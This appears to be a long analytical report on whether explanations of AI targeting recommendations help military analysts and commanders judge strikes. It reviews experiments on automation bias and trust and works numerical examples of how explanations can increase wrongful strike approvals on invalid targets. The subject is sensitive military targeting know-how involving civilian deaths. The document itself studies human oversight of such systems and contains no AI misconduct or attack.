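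The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 on a scale from zero to one, compared with the lowest level (zero to two deaths). The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and international regulation raised it by about as much compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between people and machines. Whether American adversaries had adopted the technology did not significantly affect trust.

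Lushenko presents these results as evidence against scholars who think military personnel defer to machines uncritically. They do show that the officers' stated trust depended on sensible considerations. But an officer who says he distrusts a fully autonomous weapon may still click "accept" on a recommendation when he has 300 more to review, and the West Point results give reason to doubt that general attitudes predict such choices. The survey also specified how precise the technology was and how many civilians it killed, which an operator deciding about one building does not know in advance.

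Explanation was not among the nine features in the survey, so the results do not show whether an officer would have trusted an imprecise system more if it gave its reasons, or would have cared only about precision.

### From experiments to combat

None of these experiments tested explanations of individual outputs. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and the West Point study, participants learned who was advising them and how much testing the adviser had been through. The labels in the Australian experiment named an object but did not explain why the software had recognised it. The results are therefore evidence of how much people trust AI before they see an explanation, but only indirect evidence of how an explanation would change that trust. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust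 more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) discusses a study of explanations in which Israeli personnel also showed aversion to AI advice.

West Point cadets may judge AI advice better than most military users would. Horowitz, who worked on the study, said their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Kahn and colleagues want similar tests on sergeants, older officers and members of other services. A sergeant with 15 years' experience might know the enemy's equipment far better than a cadet but have had no classes on AI. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that one of these differences could increase his reliance on AI and the other could reduce it.

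The tasks were also easier than targeting in some respects. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst in targeting often starts from the system's answer. The experiments could not detect errors of omission, such as failing to look for a clinic next to the target.

Another difference from the laboratory may make automation bias worse in combat. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, and participants saw it for only ten tasks. A targeting system that is right 95% of the time would give its operators long runs of good advice and little practice at rejecting bad advice. Operators could therefore review a more accurate system's advice less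 attentively, and the low error rate at West Point might not last through a month of operations.

Danger might also make people more cautious, since a cadet who misidentifies a drawing of an aircraft puts no one at risk. The effect of working in a group is equally hard to predict. Colleagues can catch one another's mistakes, but Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less to each other before acting. Four reviewers working as a team may therefore offer less protection against mistakes than four separate opinions would.

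Superiors can also decide how far an operator is allowed to distrust a system. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. They point out that if procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting errors, even when each operator would have been properly sceptical if left alone. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. An experiment could give some teams strict orders and others freedom to refuse, and show all of them the same wrong recommendations.

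## The Israeli experiments on explanation and strike approval

Few experiments have shown military personnel explanations of AI targeting advice and recorded what they then decided. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports the most direct test. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a military's AI decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times the number of cadets in the West Point study.

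The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before there were results, sets out two rival predictions. Personnel might defer to AI-generated intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limitations and about who would be accountable for a mistake. To test these predictions, the researchers planned to give personnel target intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios.

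The second prediction was better supported. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, attributes this change to "explainable AI" features and adds that they led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

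The result counts against the view that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Participants gave less weight to the machine's advice than to an officer's, on a task much closer to targeting than identifying drawings of aircraft. The information on the screen also affected their decisions, whereas AI inputs did not detectably change the decisions of trainees in the Australian Army Research Centre's experiments. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

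### How the gap could have closed

Suppose that, without the extra detail, participants approved 60% of strikes proposed by officers and 45% of those proposed by the system. The gap would disappear if approvals for the system rose to 60%, if approvals for the officers fell to 45%, or if both ended up at 52%. The first change would expose people living near the targets to more strikes, and the second to fewer. The abstract's statement that explanations reduced aversion suggests the first. But if the study measured aversion as the gap between the two sources, that statement could describe any of the three outcomes, and Shereshevsky's essay mentions only that the gap disappeared.

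How participants came to see the explanations also matters. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's post says that only the second experiment included explanatory data, which consisted of three points of source data for each strike scenario. This is weak evidence about the study's design, but if the commenter is right, the result needs to be interpreted more carefully in two ways.

In a comparison between the two experiments, participants would not have been randomly assigned to see an explanation or go without. The people in the second experiment might have included more reservists, or answered in a quieter month of the war, and either difference could have changed how they felt about the system. It is also easy to mistake a smaller gap for no gap. If each experiment had 1,000 people, half of them assigned to each source and each making one decision, and approval rates were near 50%, the margin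 of error on the gap would be about 6 percentage points. A gap of 8 points in the first experiment would then be statistically significant, while a gap of 4 points in the second would not. Yet the drop from 8 to 4 could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points. These margins would be narrower if each person judged several scenarios.

The other is that source data, like the aerial and the staff cars in the invented case, are evidence about the target, not about how the model reached its score. An analyst would have just as much reason to think the building is a command post if an officer had told her about them. The experiment would then support showing operators the evidence behind a recommendation, but it would provide little evidence on whether knowing how the software reached its score helps them.

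This reading is quite favourable to the participants. When people know only who is recommending a strike, "an intelligence officer" suggests that somebody has watched the video and asked the obvious questions. Once they can look at the evidence, the recommender's identity tells them less and ought to affect them less. The gap would have closed because participants were judging the target instead of guessing how carefully the recommendation had been made. A follow-up experiment could test this by presenting the three facts to some participants as the system's grounds and to others as general background on the target. If both groups approved equally often, the facts themselves would explain the effect, rather than their presentation as the system's grounds.

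### What the comparison with human officers can show

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky call the lower approval rate for the system "algorithmic aversion". Whether this aversion was a mistake depends on how accurate the system was compared with the officers. Participants may also have trusted the officers too much, in which case their doubt about the system was closer to how they should have viewed both.

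The finding of no automation bias has the same limit. Suppose that participants should refuse half of 100 proposed strikes, but they approve 80 when the proposals come from officers and 70 when they come from the system. They trust the system less than they trust officers, yet they still approve at least 20 of its 50 bad proposals. The experiments are therefore good evidence that Israeli personnel do not favour machines over officers, which is what the project set out to learn, but much weaker evidence that personnel rely on machines only as much as is warranted.

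Participants' reluctance to trust the system when collateral damage was high has more than one possible interpretation. They may have been demanding more assurance because more civilians could die, as the law and most people's morals would want. They may also have been protecting themselves, since an officer who vouched for the target would share the blame for a disaster and software cannot. In either case, an explanation that overcomes this reluctance does so where a mistaken strike would kill the most people. If the recommendation is sound, the explanation ends their hesitation over a strike they would have approved on an officer's word, but if it is wrong, the explanation removes one of the last obstacles to the strike.

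According to the abstract, trust in the system also varied with people's predispositions. The commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's tables, reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the approval rate partly reflects participants' feelings about the adversary before they read about the target, which is a reason not to treat a higher rate as better.

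### One hundred recommendations

A numerical example shows the difference between approving more targets and choosing targets better. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are valid and 20 are not. Without explanations, operators approve 60 of the valid targets and 10 of the invalid ones. A developer then tries two kinds of explanation, A and B.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
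|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets approved (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 72 |
| Invalid targets approved (of 20) | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Total approvals | 70 | 95 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 77 | 88 |
| Share of valid targets approved | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Share of invalid targets approved | 50% | 95% | 20% |

A correct decision here means approving a valid target or rejecting an invalid one. Explanation A raises the number of correct decisions from 70 to 77, so a developer could truthfully report that it reduced aversion and improved accuracy. It also nearly doubles wrongful approvals, from 10 to 19. The last two rows show that operators without explanations approve valid targets more often than invalid ones, so they have some ability to tell them apart. With explanation A, they approve 95% of both and lose that ability. Accuracy rises only because most recommendations are valid, so agreeing more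 often is usually right. An operator who approved all 100 without looking would make 80 correct decisions, three more than operators who read explanation A.

Explanation B makes operators more willing to approve valid targets and less willing to approve invalid ones. They make 88 correct decisions with only six more approvals than before.

Whether A is better than no explanation depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed target. Without explanations, operators miss 20 valid targets and approve 10 invalid ones. With A, they miss 4 and approve 19. That is 16 fewer missed targets and 9 more wrongful strikes, so A is better only if a wrongful strike is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a missed target (16 divided by 9). Few people would accept that tradeoff if the invalid targets are relief offices. They might if a wrongful strike means wasting a missile on an empty shed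 while the missed targets are rocket launchers firing at a city. B is better than no explanation however the two errors are weighted, because it reduces both.

An experimenter who recorded only approvals would rank A and B in the wrong order. A raises approvals by 25 and B by 6, so A would seem much more effective at reducing aversion. Looking for an explanation that raises approvals by the right amount would not help either, because the same number of approvals can come from very different decisions. Operators who approve 76 of the 100 recommendations could be approving 76 valid targets and no invalid ones, which makes 96 correct decisions, or 56 valid targets and all 20 invalid ones, which makes 56.

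The published results from Israel concern strike approvals, which Shereshevsky compares by source, collateral damage and level of detail. Neither he nor the abstract reports how many of the approved strikes were on valid targets. These results can show whether explanations changed people's willingness to act on the system's advice relative to an officer's, but not whether the change resembled A or B. To distinguish the two, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong, as Horowitz and Kahn did by randomising whether their advice was correct. Having people answer before they see the advice, as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets, also helps because researchers can then see which way the advice moved their answers.

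Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky may still be right that explanations improved judgement (explanation B). The phrase "more thoughtful evaluations" fits that account, but how strongly it supports it depends on what the researchers measured, which the abstract doesn't specify. If participants who saw explanations became more willing to approve strikes with strong evidence and less willing to approve those with weak evidence, that would be close to showing better judgement. If they only took longer or gave longer reasons, the evidence would be weaker, because people can also use extra time to justify a bad strike.

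Their concern about aversion is also serious. In the example, operators without explanations reject 20 valid targets. An explanation that persuades them to approve these targets does much good, provided it does not also persuade them to approve invalid ones.

### From the replica to a headquarters

The experiments compare a human source with a machine, but Israeli procedure combines the two. An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes rules of the Israeli military's Intelligence Directorate under which a trained and authorised human analyst must always identify the target. Commanders then make the final decision. If staff follow these rules, an analyst has usually endorsed a machine's recommendation before a commander sees it.

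The aversion in the experiments may therefore matter most for the analyst, who sees the system's output first. The commander then receives the recommendation from a person, and the experiments suggest that he will approve it more readily for that reason. His extra trust is justified if the analyst spent an hour on the building, but not if she clicked "accept" after 20 seconds, because then nobody has really checked the machine's recommendation. He might notice this if the recommendation stated what the analyst looked at and for how long, but an explanation of the software's reasons would not reveal it.

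The experiments do not contradict the anonymous officers' accounts of Lavender. Participants knew that researchers would read their answers and were free to doubt the system, whereas the officers were reportedly told to trust Lavender.

Shereshevsky thinks the greater danger is the number of targets that these systems can produce. He developed this argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and presents it as theory, not as a finding of the experiments. In his hypothetical example, a traditional process led by people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day. He worries even about lawful strikes, since armed forces have often spared lawful targets only because they lacked the capacity to attack them all.

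His figures also suggest that the number of recommendations can affect wrongful approvals more than the quality of the explanations does. Fifty targets a day is 18,250 a year. If a fifth of them were invalid, as in the example, operators without explanations would approve 1,825 invalid targets a year. Explanation A would raise that to nearly 3,500, and explanation B would cut it to 730. A slower process that produced 100 recommendations a year, with the same share of invalid targets and no explanations, would lead to 10 wrongful approvals. Operators using the faster system with explanation B would judge each recommendation far more accurately but still approve 73 times as many invalid targets.

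## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

The published results on Israeli strike approvals do not show whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Other researchers have tested this with tasks that have a correct answer, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a hidden soldier or counting the sedans in a car park.

A few of these experiments have used military or intelligence tasks, all simpler than reviewing a recommended command post. "Explanation" means something different in nearly every one.

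### Hidden soldiers at Fort Sill

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. They worked alone or with an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Relying on the aid too much was more common than relying on it too little, whatever its accuracy.

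Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, gave students at Cameron University a similar task in three studies. The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. One such reason might be that a shadow can look like a crouching man. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

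A student who knows that shadows cause the aid to make errors could catch those errors by looking harder at shadows, but the students seem mostly to have used this knowledge to excuse the errors. Excusing them helps if the aid is good and people have lost trust in it after seeing a few mistakes. If the aid is poor, the same explanation leads people to follow more bad advice. Likewise, an analyst who learns that her system sometimes confuses command posts with relief offices could start checking for relief offices, or she could simply stop worrying when it gets one wrong.

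### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

Canadian researchers tested a more modest kind of information: how often the aid is right. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three of their experiments. The aid imitated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to whoever is in the sights. A transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet sends back a reply. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend without a working transponder, so the soldier has to decide how much weight to give the missing reply.

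The researchers measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how ready she is to shoot (response bias). The usual formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of enemies she shoots, F is the share of friends she shoots, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A soldier who shoots 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a sensitivity of about 2. So does one who shoots 93% of enemies and 31% of friends. He is quicker to fire, but no better at telling them apart.

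The best response bias depends on how reliable the aid is. Suppose 80% of the people who send no reply are enemies, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The soldier should then fire unless what she sees is more than four times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy (80 divided by 20). If only 60% are enemies, the limit falls to one and a half times. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, both limits fall to a quarter of these values. The researchers could compare the best bias with the actual one to tell whether someone relied on the aid too much or too little.

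Participants found it hard to work out the aid's reliability for themselves. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their beliefs about its reliability were only loosely related to their reliance. When the researchers told participants the aid's true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. Another experiment compared ways of displaying reliability. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better with a symbol that faded as reliability fell, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when one display showed both its answer and its reliability.

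These results favour testing and training, since participants used the aid well without learning why it gave a particular answer. But the researchers had built the aid and knew its true reliability. An armed force has to estimate reliability from trials, which may not match later conditions, as with the Air Force's target recogniser.

### Imagery analysts counting cars

Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested people whose jobs are much closer to those of targeting staff. He recruited 75 American analysts with a background in satellite imagery, of whom 47 finished the study. They averaged about eight years of experience. Each counted the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, some of which also showed similar-looking hatchbacks and two-door cars.

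Half of the recruits were to see a single number from an AI. The others were to see estimates from six models and a table of statistics on how well each model fitted its data. They could pick the best model by finding the lowest scores. In Hood's sample image, the six estimates were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24. Analysts who saw the table made 3.94 errors on average, compared with 6.06 for those who saw one number.

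This is weak evidence for explanations, because the table had no real AI reasoning to explain. The AI was fictitious, and its advice was a random number from a range centred on the true count, so the table could not have shown an analyst which car the software had misread. Analysts with the table did not follow the advice detectably more or less than the others. Hood suggests that they worked harder. Alternatively, seeing six estimates that ran from 4 to 26 may have made it obvious that they needed to count the cars themselves. In either case, the table helped because it made analysts look at the image again, and a warning that the software was guessing might have worked as well.

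In a second experiment, Hood asked 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to count the mistakes in passages of text. People who saw the detailed format again made fewer errors. When people could choose their format, 68% chose the simple one, and they did about as well with it as those who saw the table. These results are hard to interpret because many people dropped out. Of the 62 people who had a choice, 55 finished, compared with 28 of the 62 who had none. If people who were struggling gave up, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

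### Drone alerts with a dashboard or a chatbot

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment that used a working model and real explanations of its outputs. The model is meant to detect cyberattacks on drones, such as false signals or floods of traffic that block communication. The 57 participants had experience with AI, though not necessarily with drones, and all reviewed the same 20 alerts. For each alert, they gave an answer before using the system's explanations and could change it afterwards.

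A third of the participants saw only the model's verdict. Another third had a dashboard that showed how much each measurement had contributed to the verdict and what change would have reversed it. They could also use it to test their own changes. The rest could ask a chatbot about the same evidence in ordinary language. The model was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. The researchers chose alerts on which the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, so that participants could not simply follow the confident verdicts.

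| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Gave the right final answer | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong at first, right advice: switched to the advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right at first, wrong advice: kept own answer | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but only to about the 70% that someone would have scored by agreeing with every verdict. Chatbot users rated their explanations slightly more useful than dashboard users rated theirs (4.10 against 3.90). When the model contradicted chatbot users' correct answers, they gave those answers up nearly nine times in ten.

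The averages also show that the gain came from people accepting more of the model's right verdicts, since they got no better at catching wrong ones. If each alert had only two possible answers, people who saw just the verdict accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. People with the dashboard accepted about 13 and 4.2, and those with the chatbot about 13 and 4.8. Even if more answers were possible, the chatbot group must have accepted at least 3.8 wrong verdicts, because they agreed with the model on 17.8 of the 20 alerts and only 14 of its verdicts were right.

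Each group had only 19 people, and the table's last row is based on only a few alerts per person, because it counts only those of the model's six wrong alerts that the participant had first judged correctly. The significance tests compared all three groups together, so it is not certain that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues think the chatbot's fluent answers may have made the advice easier to accept without looking at the data. This matters for armed forces that want their analysts to examine evidence through a language model.

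### What civilian experiments found

The body of civilian research is larger, and its results are mostly similar. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave online workers three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition of each task had about 100 participants. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument, which the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book because no software they tried could write a reasonable one.

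On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing confidence in any of the tasks. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a person did not help, although people found the human ones more useful.

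Two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall scores. When the AI was right, an explanation of its answer made people more likely to answer correctly. When it was wrong about a beer review or a logic question, the explanation made them less accurate than seeing only its confidence did. DARPA's managers had reported from their own programme that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, so the findings conflict on the cases that matter most in targeting.

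Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people working alone could get these reviews right. Participants also learned the correct answer after every review, so they may have seen the AI fail at something easy and stopped relying on it. One wrote that he had given up on its advice after two mistakes and then read every review carefully.

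Showing confidence worked well partly because this AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. The researchers had calibrated it, and seven of the AI's eight mistakes on the 50 reviews in each set fell in the half where it was less confident. Neither the explanations nor the confidence scores helped people much with confident mistakes like the eighth.

Earlier studies had often reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI alone would usually have done better. In one study, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was off by $200,000. If the person is there to catch the AI's errors, a team result worse than the AI's does not show that the person adds anything.

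*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments, most from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. It lists two common kinds of explanation, showing which features mattered and showing similar examples, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. It lists displaying the AI's uncertainty as having no effect either, which seems to conflict with the Canadian results. This may be because the Canadian participants learned a true overall figure that they had been unable to estimate, but nobody has compared the two directly. Designs that made people think before accepting advice, or gave them a second opinion, did better.

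Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or online workers, and nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to what they knew. A trained analyst may benefit more from an explanation than someone unfamiliar with the task. According to the same review, Romeo and Conti's survey of research on automation bias treats explanations as one of several influences on that bias, which also include expertise and knowledge of AI.

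### When checking costs less than solving

If explanations usually fail to help people catch errors, the exceptions may show what a useful explanation needs. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people often over-rely on AI because they decide that checking its answer isn't worth the effort. They had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Finding a route through a large maze is hard, but checking one that is already drawn is easy, because a line that runs through a wall must be wrong. Explanations that made checking easier in this way reduced over-reliance.

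An explanation helps when using it to check the answer takes less effort than solving the problem alone. People do not need one for an easy task, and if the explanation is as hard to work through as the task, they may as well accept the advice or start from scratch. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, among others, for the finding that people over-rely on advice more when tasks are harder and when explanations are more elaborate.

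How carefully people check also depends on how much being right matters to them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* gives the example of an email to one's boss, which people will check more carefully than an AI's assessment of a tweet's mood.

This account explains much of the other evidence. In Bansal and colleagues' study, only about 5% of the participants whose comments mentioned or could have mentioned explanations said they had used one to check the AI's reasoning. This was rarest on the logic questions, which the researchers suggest was because checking an argument took much more work than glancing at highlighted words. Senoner and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found that factory workers and radiologists inspected images better when they were given visual explanations, in the form of heat maps that marked the suspicious part. An inspector who sees a red patch on a circuit board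 can check that spot for a fault.

An explanation that is quick to check helps only if the check can also expose mistakes. Suppose 8% of a system's recommendations are wrong and an operator needs two minutes to check the evidence in each explanation. If the check exposes half of the wrong ones, she spends 50 minutes for every error she catches (2 ÷ (0.08 × 0.5)). If it exposes only one in 20, she spends more than eight hours. Investigating every building from scratch for an hour, and catching nine errors in ten, would take about 14 hours per error, so the explanation saves much less time in the second case.

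The invented command post shows why a check might expose so little. The explanation cites an aerial, and the analyst looks at the video and finds the aerial. She has confirmed that the explanation describes the building correctly, but a relief office could have the same aerial, and the score had counted it already. A line through a maze either reaches the exit or doesn't. An aerial on a roof is compatible with both answers, and she would learn more from finding out who owns it. (She also needs to know whether the aerial really influenced the score, which is a separate problem.)

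### Making people decide first

People who see the advice before looking at the evidence may never form their own view. Bansal and colleagues suspected that their design, which put the AI's answer and highlights on top of the review, had this effect. When they put the AI's material in a separate panel for the logic questions, more people said they had worked out an answer first and used the AI to check it.

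Designers can withhold the advice until the person has given their own answer. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to make people stop and think before they accept advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance.

Answering before seeing the advice does not give much protection by itself, though. All participants in the drone experiment answered first, and those with the chatbot still abandoned most of their correct answers when the model's answer differed. The West Point cadets, who also answered first, followed wrong advice only about one time in 12. The cadets could see the aircraft themselves and had practised with feedback, whereas the drone data contained many technical measurements that participants may not have felt able to judge. Because everybody in both experiments answered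 first, neither experiment can show how much difference this made.

The drawback for targeting is that deciding first takes as much work as solving the problem alone, and armed forces buy these systems largely to avoid that work. An analyst could not investigate every building on a list of several hundred before seeing the scores, but she could answer a narrower question first. The software could show her the video and ask what she thinks the building is for before displaying its classification of the building as a command post. If she answers "some kind of aid office", the later recommendation would have to change an opinion she has already recorded. A headquarters could also reserve the procedure for targets near civilians, or for a random sample of the list.

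### Showing the situation around the target

Another approach is to tell the operator more about the surroundings and less about the recommendation. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2009) compares two kinds of equipment for preventing friendly fire. One is a device that electronically queries whoever a soldier aims at, and the other is a display of where friendly units are. The device gives an answer about one person, while the display shows the surroundings, so the soldier can see that a friendly patrol is down the street before she aims at anyone.

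Context for a recommended building might mean a map of clinics and relief agencies, the date of the last review, or the number of people who sleep next door. This information can help with errors of omission, such as overlooking a new clinic that was not factored into the score.

Context can also mislead. In another of the Canadian experiments that Bryant summarises, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. They read a short briefing before each set of 12 encounters, and they reported more enemies when the briefing warned of a general threat. They did not correctly identify significantly more of the real enemies, and they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, though this difference was only marginally significant. In signal detection terms, the warning seems to have changed their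 bias without improving their sensitivity.

That briefing gave the reservists general expectations but no information about the person in front of them. A map showing a clinic next to the target is much more specific and would probably help more, but the experiment does not test this. It does suggest that operators will find more command posts in files headed "enemy command network" than in files headed "unidentified building". Bryant warns more generally that a wrong picture of the surroundings can make a soldier slower to notice important details and more likely to misread them.

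### Evidence for and against each possibility

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposes that the software should help people weigh several possible answers by showing the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one answer and justifying it. In the invented case, the analyst would see "command post" and "relief office" side by side. Encrypted radio traffic and cars arriving at night would count towards a command post, and marked aid vehicles towards a relief office. The aerial would appear under both, so she could see that it favours neither.

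Bansal and colleagues tested an AI that, in one condition, highlighted words supporting its answer in one colour and words supporting the opposite answer in another. In a pilot study with beer reviews, people who saw both sides followed wrong advice less readily than those who saw only the case for the AI's answer, but they also did less well when the AI was right. In the main experiment, the two kinds of explanation led to similar overall accuracy.

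The researchers then tested an "adaptive" version that gave only the case for the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and both sides when it was not. People agreed less often with the answers it was unsure of, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Bansal and colleagues suggest one reason is that people who become suspicious of the AI still have to find the right answer themselves. They also think the remaining mistakes, which the AI made confidently, were hard to spot.

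This result is discouraging for Miller's idea but not a full test of it, because the AI still showed its recommended answer, which Miller proposes leaving out. Targeting also differs from judging reviews in a way that favours his idea. A reader who doubts the AI's opinion of a beer review still has to decide one way or the other, whereas an analyst who doubts that a building is a command post can leave it off the list, ask for another hour of video, or pass it to a colleague. Doubt alone can therefore prevent a wrongful strike, though it also means missing some real targets.

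The software still has to display the correct possibility. If it compares "command post" with "barracks", it may present the evidence for both fairly but give the analyst no reason to think of a relief office.

### Which recommendations an operator can check

Some targeting recommendations resemble a circuit board much more than others do. The table shows, for four hypothetical recommendations, whether checking the advice would take little effort and reveal an error.

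| Recommendation | Explanation | Quick check | Would it expose a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This vehicle is a rocket launcher | An outline around the part of the image that the software recognised | Look at that part of the image | Often, if the image is clear |
| This building is a command post | An aerial and encrypted radio traffic | Find out who owns the aerial | Sometimes, if the records are good |
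| This man is a militant | A new phone and a new address | Confirm that both are new | Rarely, since displaced civilians also change phones and homes |
| This site is a military base | A database entry, with the date of its last review | Look at a recent photograph | Often, if its use has visibly changed |

Identifying the vehicle is the closest match to the inspection tasks in which visual explanations worked. But the Australian trainees ignored labels on people they could see plainly, perhaps because they didn't need them. An explanation should be most useful when the operator could recognise the vehicle once she knew where to look but would take a long time to find it herself. Explanations help least with the rating of the man, because an operator can confirm every reason on the screen and still not know whether he fights for anyone.

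Other conditions also make wrong advice harder to catch in targeting than in the laboratory. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, but analysts often don't get that feedback. The AI in these experiments was also wrong often, on 16% of the reviews, 30% of the drone alerts and 35% of the logic questions, so people had more reason to keep checking it than they would with a more accurate targeting system.

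The higher stakes in targeting should instead make people check advice more carefully than they would when judging beer reviews, because a family's lives may depend on it. But the analyst who does the checking doesn't suffer the harm if the advice is wrong. She will weigh her effort against that harm, as the experiments assume, only if she has time to check and her organisation treats carefully rejecting advice as part of the job.

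## Whether an explanation is true to the system and its data

An analyst can confirm an explanation against drone video and still not know whether the software relied on the features the explanation names, or whether the software's other data were still accurate. Even an exact account of how the system works does not show that its data are accurate, because the system may be relying on an old mistake.

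### Three pieces of evidence and their dates

Suppose the score of 0.92 comes from a system much simpler than a real one. It considers only radio traffic, vehicle movement, and an entry in an intelligence database that lists the building as a command post. It starts from a baseline of −2.0, for a building with none of these, and adds a fixed amount for each one it finds:

−2.0 + 1.3 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 2.5

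The system then turns this total, t, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t), which always gives a result between 0 and 1. A total of 2.5 gives about 0.92, and the baseline alone gives about 0.12.

| Evidence | Amount added | Score without it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio traffic | 1.3 | 0.77 | Intercepts from this week |
| Vehicle movement | 1.2 | 0.79 | Drone video from the last two nights |
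| Database entry | 2.0 | 0.62 | An analyst's listing from nine years ago |

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It is easy here because the system only adds, so the second column explains the total completely and faithfully. The database entry contributed more than any other input. Without it, the total would be 0.5 and the probability about 0.62, which a commander might well think too low for a strike between two family homes.

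But the attribution does not show that the entry is nine years old. The system would have added the same 2.0 for an entry from yesterday, because it does not use the entry's age. The analyst can learn the age only from the last column, which describes the data's provenance, meaning where they came from, when, and who has handled them since. A faithful attribution would also not have shown that the listing of the Minab school was outdated.

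Provenance can also show that two pieces of evidence are not independent. Suppose the intercepts located the radio only to within a few streets, and somebody assigned it to this building because the database already listed a command post there. The attribution would still show the radio traffic and the database entry as separate support. But if the entry is wrong, the analyst has to discount both, which leaves a total of −0.8 and a probability of about 0.31.

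A developer could make the system account for the age of its entries, for example by halving the weight of any entry that nobody has reviewed for five years. The total would then be 1.5 and the score about 0.82. But a clerk who moves old records into a new format may give them all a new date without anyone having looked at the buildings, so the system and the analyst both need the date of the last review.

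### Attributions and heat maps for complex models

Real systems rarely just add up the effects of their inputs. For example, radio traffic might count for more when cars arrive at the same time, so neither input has a fixed weight. Software has to estimate the contributions, either by changing inputs and observing the output or by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original.

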